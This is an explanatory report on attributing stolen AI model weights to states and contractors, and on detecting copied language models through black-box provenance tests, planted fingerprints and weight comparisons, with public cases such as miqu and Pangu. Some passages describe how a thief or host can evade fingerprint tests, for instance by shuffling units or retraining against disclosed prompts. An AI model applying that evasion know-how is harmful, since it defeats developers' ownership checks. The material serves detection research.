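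Both sides seem partly right. The sceptics are mostly talking about technical evidence, but governments with good intelligence have much more than that. However, the record of successes is a biased sample, because a wrong attribution that nobody corrects looks like a right one. Better tracing of machines also helps little in attributing an intrusion to a government if the intruder works for a private company.

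### From contractor to state: i-Soon

In February 2024 someone leaked several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files included contracts, product manuals and employees' chats, and they showed that i-Soon worked for China's police, intelligence service and army. Outsiders seldom see such records of a hacking company's work for a government.

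In March 2025 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. According to prosecutors, i-Soon billed the police and the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the main civilian intelligence service, between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Officials requested some intrusions, while i-Soon carried out others on its own initiative and then sold, or tried to sell, the data to at least 43 police and MSS bureaus across China. The defendants were at large when prosecutors unsealed the charges, so these remain allegations.

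Under a no-theft pledge, it matters whether a hacking company stole a model at an official's request or stole it first and looked for a buyer afterwards. A request from an official who named the target would be close to proof that the state conducted the theft. If the company stole first, officials might not have known about the theft until the company offered them the model. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes a method for correcting false positives of this kind, in which technical evidence correctly identifies the hackers but wrongly suggests that a state was behind them.

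### QTFY and its customers

The FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force describe a similar business in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory dated 26 August 2026. The advisory attributes the group QTFY to Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, founded in 2018. The company's hackers include former soldiers, who use their contacts to win contracts, and some of them have bought and sold stolen access on freelance markets.

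QTFY built a scanning system that could test websites against more than 200 known methods of attack. The system processed over two million tasks on one day in 2024. QTFY also built a relay network, QTRouter, out of hijacked devices, rented cloud servers and commercial proxy services. In May 2024 QTFY hackers took data from more than 300 organisations, including US defence contractors and universities. That September they used previously unknown software flaws against three US Department of Energy laboratories. They were careless about hiding their identity and put the group's initials in an email account that received complaints from victims.

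The advisory gives two kinds of evidence about the state's role. First, the company had business relationships with MSS units as of June 2026. One of them, Unit 9086 in Guangxi, had also signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. Second, the agencies report that Chinese government personnel in several places used QTRouter themselves. They inferred this from distinctive user agent strings, which software sends to identify itself when it connects. These strings don't identify the user's employer, so the agencies presumably had other information that tied them to officials.

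This is good evidence that the state buys from QTFY and uses its tools, but weaker evidence of the state's involvement in any particular theft. The advisory lists targets from 2018 to 2026 but has no information on who, if anyone, ordered each operation. If QTFY had stolen a model in one of these operations, an accuser could show that the contractor had government customers, but would still have to show that those customers knew about the model.

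### What would show that a government knew

Lin notes that if a warship fires a missile, other countries hold its government responsible, and that government has the burden of proving that the captain acted alone. Unlike uniformed forces, hackers wear no insignia, and no comparable rule puts the burden of proof on a state that hires them.

Jason Healey's *Beyond Attribution* (2012) sets out a ten-step scale of state responsibility. It runs from governments that forbid an attack and help to stop it, through those that ignore, encourage or order it, to those that carry it out themselves. "Knowingly support" fits somewhere in the middle. A government that knows about a theft and does nothing has not obviously supported it. The "Chinese government awareness" of distillation alleged in a 2026 US advisory would not be enough by itself to show support.

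The most convincing evidence would date from before the theft, such as a contract or message naming the AI developer, a payment for access to its network, or proof that an official supplied an unpublished software flaw for the intrusion. Evidence that officials used the same relay network as the intruders in the same week would also help, but only if investigators could distinguish the officials' traffic from other users'.

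Evidence from after the theft is harder to interpret. Suppose an MSS bureau knowingly buys stolen weights from a contractor who took them without being asked. The bureau could argue that it did not support the theft, which was already over. That argument gets weaker with each purchase, because a contractor who expects to sell stolen models has a reason to steal more. A record of repeated purchases could therefore be stronger evidence of support than any single sale.

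A conviction for economic espionage does not by itself show that a government broke its pledge. As Eichensehr (2020) notes, the US offence requires that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The judge threw out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions on that element. Compliance with the pledge depends instead on what the government knew about the thief. A hacker could be guilty of espionage because he hoped to sell a model to a foreign government that knew nothing about him.

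## Testing a rival's service for a copied model

Logs and intelligence can show how a theft happened, but a developer can also look for the stolen model itself. If a company in the rival country offers a suspicious model through an API, the developer can run a black-box test, which uses only the model's answers and compares them with those of the developer's own model. A white-box test, which examines the weights, is much more accurate, but a company that keeps its weights secret is unlikely to agree to one.

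Matching answers are weak evidence of copying by themselves, because language models learn from much the same public text and unrelated ones often agree. A retrained copy also won't always agree with the original, so differing answers don't rule out copying. The tester needs to know how similar unrelated models normally are before calling two models suspiciously similar.

### The provenance test

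*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a fairly simple way to test whether one model derives from another. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each time calculating a probability for every possible next token. The test gives both models short unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and compares their most likely next tokens. It avoids prompts like "To be or not to", which almost any model would continue with "be".

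The tester sends the same T prompts to the suspect model, g, and its supposed parent, f. The similarity between them is the share of prompts on which their tokens match:

μ = (1/T) × Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

Here xⱼ is the j-th prompt, and the term in the sum is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't.

No fixed value of μ indicates copying, because μ depends on how much someone retrained the copy and how predictable the prompts are. So the tester also measures the share of matches, μᵢ, between the suspect and each of several control models, which are unrelated to the suspect but have similar abilities to the parent. The tester concludes that the suspect is derived from the parent only if μ exceeds every μᵢ by more than chance would plausibly explain.

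Each comparison with a control produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the suspect were really no closer to the parent than to the control. Several comparisons give chance several opportunities to produce a small p-value, so the test uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, and the k-th must not exceed α/(m − k + 1), where α is the accepted overall risk of a false positive, usually 5%. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005, the next at most about 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. If any of them fails, the test does not report a derived model. (Requiring the suspect to pass every comparison at the 5% level would already keep the risk within 5%, so the correction makes the test a little stricter than necessary.)

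### A worked example

Suppose the tester sends 1,000 prompts to each model. The suspect matches the parent on 640 of them and the closest control on 560. Nikolić and colleagues use a z-test, which divides the gap between the two shares by the amount that such a gap typically varies by chance. The two shares average 0.60, so if the results were independent samples,

z = (0.64 − 0.56) / √(0.60 × 0.40 × 2/1,000) ≈ 3.7

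If the suspect were no closer to the parent than to this control, a gap this large would appear about once in 7,600 tests (p ≈ 0.00013). This is well below the strictest of the ten thresholds. The other controls match the suspect less often, so their p-values are even smaller. The test therefore classifies the suspect as derived from the parent.

However, the samples aren't independent, because every model receives the same prompts, and most models continue the easy ones in the same way. The informative prompts are those on which the suspect matches the parent or the control but not both. If the suspect matches both on 500 prompts, it matches only the parent on 140 and only the control on 60. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, then gives z = (140 − 60)/√(140 + 60), or about 5.7. If the suspect matched both on only 200 prompts, the smallest overlap these totals allow, z would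 be about 2.8. The overlap is probably large in practice, so the plain z-test probably understates the evidence, but the tester has to keep the answer to each prompt to find out.

A large z shows only that the suspect is closer to the parent than to these particular controls, which can happen without copying. GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium, two early OpenAI models trained separately, agreed on 64% of prompts, the same share as in the example. The average pair of models in that comparison agreed on only 33%. If a tester used GPT-2 medium as the parent and had no close relative of it among the controls, GPT-2 large would probably look like a copy. A model trained on the parent's answers could also resemble it without containing any of its weights. Finally, μ is the same whichever model came first, so it can't show which is the original, or whether both derive from a third.

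### Accuracy, on fairly small models

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the real derivations (its recall), and 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real (its precision).

Those figures are for a tester who doesn't know which parent model to suspect. A developer that fears a theft would suspect its own model, and when the researchers named the parent in advance, precision rose to nearly 100%. But they used equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs in this trial, and mostly picked the false parents at random. An actual investigation might begin because two models resemble each other, so similar but unrelated pairs would be more common than in the trial.

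Using more prompts catches more copying but also produces more false positives. On the benchmark of smaller models, raising the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 increased recall from 56% to 77% but reduced precision from 95% to 92%. A larger sample reveals fainter similarities, some of which have causes other than copying.

The choice of controls matters much more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on a benchmark of well-trained general models and below 10% on a more varied one. The varied benchmark included models for medicine and programming, and two programming models can easily look related if all the controls are general models. Controls derived from the parent cause the opposite mistake by making a real copy's similarity to the parent look ordinary. A company accused on the basis of this test therefore has good reason to ask for the list of controls.

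The largest model in these trials had 4 billion parameters, 250 times fewer than a trillion-parameter model. The formula doesn't depend on model size. But if better models converge on the same likely next word, unrelated frontier models may agree more often than unrelated small ones, which would narrow the gap the test relies on. The published results aren't enough to determine whether this happens.

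### Natural, planted and statistical fingerprints

The provenance test relies on a natural fingerprint, a pattern that training happened to leave in the model. Natural fingerprints need no preparation, so a developer can look for one after a theft. The developer can compare its model's general behaviour with the suspect model's, as the provenance test does, or find odd prompts that make its own model give a particular answer and check whether the suspect model gives the same one.

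A planted fingerprint is a secret query and answer that the developer trains into the model before anyone steals it. *Construction-Driven Injection* (July 2026) assumes much the same situation as a weight theft: the thief has all the weights, offers the model as a black box, and may retrain it or filter out strange queries. In its test, the tester sends the secret query and checks whether the suspect's answer begins with the agreed text. An unrelated model would hardly ever produce that text by accident, so even a few matches are strong evidence of copying. Planting a fingerprint can make the model slightly worse, and it doesn't help if the model has already been stolen.

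Terminology varies. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "fingerprint" only for natural patterns and calls planted ones "watermarks". The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* distinguishes both from text watermarks, which trace a piece of writing rather than a model.

A statistical watermark is a slight bias in word choice that follows a secret rule. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) describes versions that appear only in answers on certain subjects, such as mathematics or medicine. Suppose the rule favours half of all words, and the watermarked model uses favoured words 55% of the time instead of 50%. No single sentence would look unusual, but 1,000 words would contain about 550 favoured words instead of 500, an excess of roughly three times the usual chance variation. The bias has to be in the weights to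 survive a theft, because a thief who takes only the weights would not get a bias that the developer's server adds while generating text.

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu et al., 2025) objects to natural fingerprints on the grounds that anyone who can query a model can find unusual prompts and answers for it, and then claim to own it. This matters when one government accuses another, because the accused state could say that the accuser had only collected prompts on which the two models happened to agree. A developer could weaken that reply by lodging its prompts with a third party before sending any to the suspect. A planted fingerprint that an outside body registered before the theft would be even harder to dismiss.

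### Benchmarks with retrained and disguised models

Much of the early evidence came from tests on conveniently chosen models. Shao and colleagues built a common benchmark, LeaFBench, from seven base models with 1.1 billion to 14 billion parameters. It has 149 versions of these models, including some that are fine-tuned, compressed or merged with other models, and some that run with hidden instructions or random sampling. Each trial pairs one of 13 source models with one of the 149 versions, for a total of 1,937 pairs.

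The usual score is the AUC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen derived model as more similar to the source than a randomly chosen unrelated model. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Every black-box method Shao and colleagues tried scored below 0.72, while the best tests with access to the weights reached 0.995. They concluded that black-box methods were still too unreliable for practical auditing.

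That looks much worse than the provenance test's results, but that study didn't include the provenance test, and its conditions were harder. For the provenance test, Nikolić and colleagues could send unfinished sentences directly to openly available models and read off the next token, with no hidden instructions affecting the output.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) improved on the LeaFBench scores with a method that compares how the two models' answers change when the question changes slightly. The method takes four programming questions and makes four altered copies of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. Each model answers all 20 versions ten times, which gives 200 answers per model. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method averages the ten lists for each version. It then subtracts the original question's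 average from each altered copy's average to find the change that the misspellings caused.

A model's answers may shift in the same general direction whatever the misspelling. SetPrint therefore subtracts the model's average change from each change, then measures how closely the remaining differences match between the two models. ZeroPrint, an earlier method from *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), also alters the questions but compares only summaries of the changes. The table compares both with older methods on LeaFBench.

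| Method | What it compares | AUC | Derived models caught at 1% false alarms | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEF | average meaning of the answers | 0.581 | 28.2% | Shao and colleagues |
| LLMmap | answers, using a trained classifier | 0.632 | 25.3% | Shao and colleagues |
| MET | the statistical spread of the answers | 0.654 | 35.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| TRAP | answers to specially built prompts | 0.712 | 22.7% | Shao and colleagues |
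| ZeroPrint | summaries of how answers change | 0.721 | 32.0% | Han and colleagues |
| SetPrint | matching changes in the answers | 0.776 | 40.3% | Han and colleagues |

The column for 1% false alarms is the most useful to an accuser, who needs to avoid blaming an innocent company. Suppose a developer has other evidence that puts the chance of copying at 20%. In 100 such cases, SetPrint would flag about 8 of the 20 copies and about 1 of the 80 unrelated models, so a flag would raise the chance to about 91%. If the developer instead tested every service on the market and only 1 in 100 was a copy, a flag would raise the chance to only 29%. A negative result is weak evidence in either case. With a 20% starting chance, it would lower the chance only to about 13%.

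Even these figures slightly overstate how well the tests work, since they assume the tester knows where to set the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate. LeaFBench also counts distilled models as derived, so a score on it is not quite a measure of how well a method detects stolen weights.

Specially built prompts can do much better than the older ones in the table. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) start with multiple-choice questions and use full access to the developer's own model to find a short piece of added text that changes its answer from, say, B to an unlikely choice, D. They keep the prompt only if D is improbable without the added text and probable with it. The tester then sends 20 of these secret prompts to the suspect model and counts how often it gives the unlikely answer chosen for each. The suspect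 model returns only a letter, so differences in style or wording hardly matter.

The method's average AUC was 0.986 across four source models of 1.7 billion to 8 billion parameters. ZeroPrint, the best of the older methods in the same trial, averaged 0.913. But the trial had only 8 to 11 unrelated models for each source, far too few to measure a 1% false alarm rate. The gap between derived and unrelated models can also be narrow. For Llama 3, derived models gave the chosen answer 45% of the time and unrelated ones 29%, or about nine times versus six on 20 prompts.

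Wu and colleagues also tried the method through OpenRouter, a commercial service that passes queries to many companies' models. The source model gave the chosen answer 29% of the time, while the highest rate among three unrelated models was 12%. This showed that the method can work through an ordinary text service, but the trial didn't include retrained copies. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on the source model's answers also gave many of the chosen answers, so a positive result does not prove that anyone took the weights.

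### Retraining, wrappers and blocked queries

Further training gradually removes the similarities that black-box tests depend on. On LeaFBench, MET scored 0.725 on models tuned to follow instructions but 0.505, little better than guessing, on models with other fine-tuning. Nikolić and colleagues argue that hiding a parent completely would cost almost as much as training a new model, which would defeat the purpose of copying it. That seems right for a start-up with little money, but a well-funded laboratory might steal a model to catch up and then spend months training it further. That training could erase much of the evidence even if the laboratory wasn't trying to hide it.

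The provenance test needs only the most likely token, but many services choose each token partly at random and show only the finished text, without probabilities. The tester then has to repeat each prompt to learn which token comes up most often. If the most likely token has a 50% chance and the next a 30% chance, it takes about 50 repeats to have a 95% chance that the most likely token comes up most often. For 1,000 prompts, that would be 50,000 queries, which the service might notice or limit. A chat service might also ask what the user wants instead of continuing the prompt.

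Choosing prompts more carefully reduces the number of queries needed. Nikolić and colleagues generated 64 candidates for every prompt they used and kept the one on which known models disagreed most. This cut the number of prompts from 3,000 to 500 with no loss of accuracy, and the overlap between the two GPT-2 models fell from 64% to 16%. But the prompts are no longer a random sample, so the usual guarantees about p-values don't apply.

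Companies also put wrappers around their models. A wrapper may add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, such as telling the model to act as a medical assistant. It may also look up documents and insert them into the question. As a result, the same model can answer very differently in two products. Many wrappers also block queries that seem dangerous or off-topic, and a tester's queries often seem both.

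*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) describes a method designed for these conditions. The tester first writes questions on the service's subject, so a shopping assistant gets questions about shopping. The tester puts the same questions to a set of candidate models, then gives each candidate the first part of the service's answer and compares its continuation with the rest of that answer. Finally, the service and the candidates all answer a follow-up question about the earlier exchange. Building on the service's answer reduces the influence of the hidden instructions, because each candidate receives that answer too.

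In trials with 12 models behind 18 different system prompts, AdaptPrint identified the right model out of 27 candidates 80.6% of the time and ranked it in the top five 92.1% of the time. ZeroPrint, the best of the older methods tested, identified the right model 48.1% of the time. AdaptPrint needed three starting questions to reach this accuracy. With only one, it was right 56–66% of the time.

The difference in blocked queries was larger. An off-topic filter rejected 62% of ZeroPrint's queries, 89% of MET's and 92% of LLMmap's, but only 3 of AdaptPrint's 54 questions (about 6%). The candidates included closed commercial models from OpenAI and Google and an open model with 235 billion parameters, so these trials came closer to frontier conditions than the others. But the services ran known models behind different instructions, and a thief who also retrained the model would be harder to catch.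 A developer would also have to add its own secret model to the list of candidates, since the method can only identify listed models.

### Hosts that try to hide the copy

Most of these trials assume that the company running the suspect model isn't trying to defeat the test, but a company that knows its model is stolen has a strong reason to. In September 2025, Nasery and colleagues found that a company trying to avoid detection could fully evade eight of the ten schemes they tested. It could also make 94% of the test queries fail in one of the remaining schemes and 65% in the other.

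Researchers have since proposed schemes meant to work even when the host tries to defeat the test. In iSeal, which Xiong and colleagues published that November, part of the secret stays outside the model. A registration authority creates a secret key, which determines how a small separate program scrambles text. The developer trains its model to restore the scrambled text. After a suspected theft, a judge scrambles a new passage, sends it to the suspect service and checks how closely the reply matches the original. A model without this training returns something else. The thief has all the weights but not the key. Error-correcting codes add redundant information that helps the judge recover the passage even if the host alters the reply.

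iSeal identified the fingerprinted model every time in trials on 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters, against more than ten kinds of attack. It has a cost, however. Scores on a standard language benchmark fell by one percentage point for two of the four models in the published comparison, by three for another, and from 64% to 55% for Mistral 7B. Few developers would accept a nine-point loss in a commercial model, although the loss might be smaller in much larger ones.

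*KinGuard* (2026) deals mainly with retraining. It trains a body of knowledge into the model instead of isolated pairs of queries and answers, on the theory that later training is less likely to overwrite that knowledge. In its trials, light fine-tuning completely erased the fingerprint planted by an older scheme, Chain&Hash, but KinGuard's fingerprint survived. KinGuard's also kept working when 5% or 10% of the characters in a query were missing.

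Other designers have focused on keeping test prompts secret. Wu and colleagues found that a host who obtained some of their prompts could train the model to stop responding to those, but many undisclosed prompts kept working. The researchers got better results when they spread the added text through each question instead of putting it all at the front. Two methods that need access to the weights had similar results. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), private test inputs remained fairly effective against an attacker who knew exactly how the method worked. *AttnDiff* (2026) recommends replacing the inputs regularly, but acknowledges that its small trial does not show that the method can resist unrestricted attacks.

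These replies are promising, but the evidence for them comes mostly from their own designers, who also chose the attacks. If a developer publishes its secret prompts to support an accusation, it shows the accused company, and anyone who has stolen the model, what to remove. iSeal partly avoids this problem because the judge can use a new passage each time. But it assumes that everyone trusts the judge and the registration authority, and two rival governments would first have to agree on who those should be.

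## Comparing model weights, and public cases of recognised copying

A developer that can examine a suspect model's weights doesn't have to infer copying from its answers. This is possible if the rival publishes the weights, someone leaks them or inspectors gain access. Access to the weights makes detection much more accurate. On LeaFBench, SetPrint caught 40% of derived models at a 1% false alarm rate. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report 94%, 99% and 100% for three methods that compare weights directly, the last of which is their own.

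### Why random starting points give an exact test

Before training, a developer's software fills the model with random weights. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit combines the layer's inputs using its own weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares weights to test statistically whether two models were trained independently. The usual methods of random initialisation and training treat all the units in a layer alike, so training could just as easily have produced the same units in any other order. If two developers trained their models independently, unit 5 in one model has no special connection to unit 5 in the other. In a copy, unit 5 still resembles unit 5 of the original,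 even after a good deal of retraining.

The tester measures how similar the two models are, unit by unit, then shuffles the units of one model T times and measures again each time. If b of the shuffled versions match the other model at least as well as the real one does,

p = (1 + b) / (T + 1)

If none of 99 shuffles matches better than the real order, p is 1/100. This p-value is exact, because if the two models were independent, the real order would have a one in 100 chance of matching best. The test needs no control models, so the accused company can't object to how they were chosen. The developer needs to know only how it trained its own model, and doesn't have to trust the rival's account of how the other was trained.

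Reaching a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of shuffles. A faster version pairs each unit with the most similar unit in the other model and checks how closely the pairs follow the original order. Five units can be arranged in 120 orders and ten in about 3.6 million, so with thousands of units an accidental match is practically impossible. The test then combines the p-values from all layers.

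Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 open models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The models form 210 pairs, of which 69 are related. The test identified all 69, with some p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. The p-values of the other 141 pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for independent models. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

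Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. Code Llama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from it in next-word probabilities than two independently trained models did.

Similar training data does not seem to cause false alarms. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the exact p-values stayed above 0.05 at all four points they checked. The test therefore also counts a distilled model as independent if it was trained from its own random weights.

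### Disguised copies

A thief could easily defeat the exact test by shuffling the units before publishing the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that matches hidden activations, the numbers the units produce as the model processes a text.

In many current models, each unit in certain layers calculates two numbers, called the gate and up projections, and multiplies a transformed version of one by the other. A thief who reorders the gates has to reorder the up projections in the same way, or the model stops working properly. The tester runs both models on the same text and pairs their units twice, first by gate activations and then by up activations. The two pairings agree in a copy, however the thief shuffled the units, but should agree only by chance in unrelated models.

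Nobody has proved that last step, so the result is not an exact p-value. But it behaved like one on the 141 unrelated pairs, and the method detected every related pair. When the researchers disguised Llama 2 with changes that left its answers intact, the exact tests failed to detect it, with p-values of 0.52 and 0.32, but activation matching still identified the model.

The method also works when the two models have different sizes or architectures. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had probably used to build the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. In a harder trial, the researchers replaced each of the 32 blocks of a Llama 2 derivative, one at a time, with a wider block trained from scratch to imitate the original. Even the weakest result was about 10⁻²⁶. The trial did not test replacing all the blocks at once, which might let a thief with enough computing power evade detection.

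Zhang and Goldstein's method usually needs only the embedding table, which gives each token a list of n numbers. It finds the rotation that best lines up the two models' tables, then calculates a score, c, for how closely that rotation resembles a simple reordering of the n columns. The approximate p-value is

p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! is the number of possible reorderings, and it corrects for having picked the best one. In one trial, the researchers gave a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family a new tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. They discarded the old embedding table and trained the model on 12 billion tokens. With n = 896, a score below about 102 would not be evidence of a shared origin. The score was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens, too low to reveal the model's origin, but it reached 325.9 by the end of training, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

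The chance that an accusation is wrong is far higher than one in 10²⁰⁸⁰⁶, because somebody might have mislabelled a file or both developers might have started from the same open model. A match also doesn't show which model came first, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't yet reconstruct a family tree.

### Llama3-V and MiniCPM

People have often recognised copies by less mathematical means. In June 2024 a GitHub user called pzc163 accused the developers of Llama3-V, an open model that answers questions about images, of taking work from the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Part of the evidence came from a reading test that used rare ancient Chinese characters as questions and their modern equivalents as answers. MiniCPM's developers had not published this ability, so another team was unlikely to reproduce it by accident. Two of Llama3-V's developers apologised that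 month, and the team withdrew the model.

Comparing the two models' weights would have needed some care. Both models' names refer to Llama 3, and two image models built on the same language model would share many weights even if neither team had copied the other. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Tong and Chen, 2026) found that existing white-box tests can fail to tell such models apart. The paper's own test compares the amount of attention from each model's text tokens to the image, because that depends more on the training each team did itself.

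### Miqu and Mistral

The weights of a model called miqu appeared online in early 2024. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was a leaked Mistral model.

Zhu and colleagues later compared miqu with Llama 2 70B. The p-value was too small to represent, compared with 0.57 and 0.54 for two other models of the same size. This is very good evidence that miqu derives from Llama 2, but anyone could have retrained Llama 2, because Meta had published it. Outsiders without Mistral's file could not use a weight test to show that the model was Mistral's. Mistral could compare the two files directly or recognise its own work.

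### Pangu and Qwen

The argument over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was much less conclusive. Huawei published the model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B.

Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning some of its layers contain many alternative blocks, or "experts", and use only a few for each token. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had made it by upcycling, which means building a mixture-of-experts model from the weights of an ordinary model and then continuing training.

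Each layer of a model has four matrices of attention weights, which control how the model relates tokens to one another. For each type of matrix, the researchers measured how widely the weights vary in every layer, then rescaled the list of measurements so that only the pattern across layers mattered. They then calculated how closely the lists from two models correlate. Pangu and Qwen scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 for the four types, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

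High correlations call for caution because any two lists that rise steadily correlate strongly, whatever produced them. For example, the lists 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 have a correlation of 0.98. Neighbouring layers may also resemble each other, in which case a few dozen layers provide much less evidence than as many independent measurements. Zhang and Goldstein classify the method as giving a similarity score but no true p-value.

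The comparison group, twelve models from a handful of families, was also too small to show how often unrelated models reach 0.927. Some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. Yoon and colleagues introduced the method and made the accusation in the same paper, so readers could not tell whether the team had tried other measures that showed less similarity.

The accusers replied with more evidence on their GitHub page, re-uploaded as sweetsky123's *LLM-Fingerprint*. They conceded that one or two overlaps could be coincidences, but argued that Pangu had too many. They pointed to further similarities in the feed-forward layers, the normalisation weights and the attention biases (extra numbers that Qwen 2.5 used but most open models no longer include). These similarities aren't entirely independent of each other, however, because a team that borrowed Qwen's design might reproduce several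 of them without taking its weights.

The method also recognised several models with known origins, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from an earlier Qwen. On LeaFBench, it later detected 99% of derived models at a 1% false alarm rate. At that accuracy, a flagged model would have about a 50% chance of being a copy if 1 in 100 suspects were copies, and about a 96% chance if 1 in 5 were. But LeaFBench doesn't include upcycled models, so these percentages may not apply to Pangu.

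Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab does not appear to have published a statistical rebuttal.

The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025). The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reported that Huawei said it had properly licensed and marked the open-source components it used. That is a reasonable answer about the code, because a team can reuse a program without reusing the weights, but it doesn't explain the correlations.

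The accusers' anonymity made their other claims hard to assess. One said he was a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The group also said it had received messages supporting the accusation from people who claimed to work on Pangu, but admitted it could not confirm who they were. The original GitHub page disappeared, and the owner of the re-uploaded copy archived that copy at the end of July.

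No admission or ruling followed. Zhang and Goldstein later included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models and listed its origin as unclear. The average of 0.927 was weaker evidence than it looked, but it seems unlikely that so many overlaps arose by chance. Since both companies had published their weights, anyone could check the claim with a better test. Even a proven match would have raised questions of licensing and credit rather than weight theft, because Qwen's weights were already public.

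### Why a state's copy would be harder to recognise

Outsiders could examine Llama3-V and Pangu because their developers had published the weights. A government or company that used a stolen model would probably keep the weights secret. A state also has less reason to admit copying than a few young developers with careers to protect.

Secret test items are more promising if the rival offers a public service, since the test using ancient characters required only the model's answers. But a developer can't count on its model having an ability as unusual as reading those characters.

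Weight comparisons are also harder for outsiders to check when the original weights are secret. Anyone could check the claims about Pangu because both models' weights were public. If an American developer obtained a Chinese model's weights and announced that they matched those of its own unpublished model, outsiders would have to trust the announcement unless the developer let someone else examine its weights.

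Comparing summaries of the weights might reduce the need for trust. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces each weight matrix to a single number that later training barely changes. A developer could disclose a few hundred such numbers without giving away a working model. However, *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a related method, warns that the risk of accidental matches in large collections of models needs more study. Outsiders would also need assurance that the developer had calculated the numbers honestly and before seeing the rival's file.

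A leak like miqu's would probably offer the best opportunity to compare weights. If the stolen copy appeared online, the developer could check it against the original and establish a match almost beyond doubt, even if the thief had retrained it. But the match would not identify the thief.

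## Separating weight theft from distillation and independent training

Few thefts will end in a leak as convenient as miqu's. More often, a developer would notice only that a rival's model behaves a lot like its own. The rival may have stolen the weights or distilled the model. The two models may share training data or descend from the same open model. Or the rival may have built its model independently from published research.

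### What each explanation predicts

| Clue | Stolen weights | Distillation | Shared data or open ancestor | Independent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | almost identical until retraining | similar style | some resemblance, more with a shared ancestor | little resemblance |
| Rare errors | shared on every subject | shared mainly on subjects the rival asked about | shared where the data or ancestor had them | few in common |
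| Token-level agreement | very high, then falls with retraining | above normal | above normal | same as control models |
| Weights | match | no match if training began from new random weights | match only with a shared ancestor | no match |
| Training cost | almost none | lower than usual | usual, or lower with an ancestor | usual |
| Timing | any time after the theft, even before the original's release | after the rival gains access to the original's answers | no link to the original's release | no link to the original's release |

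Comparing weights is the best way to distinguish theft from distillation and independent training, but the developer needs access to the rival's weights. Most other clues are weaker evidence of theft than they seem, because distillation would leave much the same clues.

Similar wording alone doesn't show whether a model was stolen, distilled or trained independently. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to name the company behind stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but accuracy on the other eight companies' texts was at most 35%. The AI judges usually mistook Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, for Claude, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for OpenAI's GPT. Judges may favour famous companies when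 they have to guess, but that wouldn't explain why they linked Kimi to Claude and Qwen to GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest distillation as a possible reason, but a stolen copy would produce the same resemblance, and so might training on a lot of Claude's writing from the public web.

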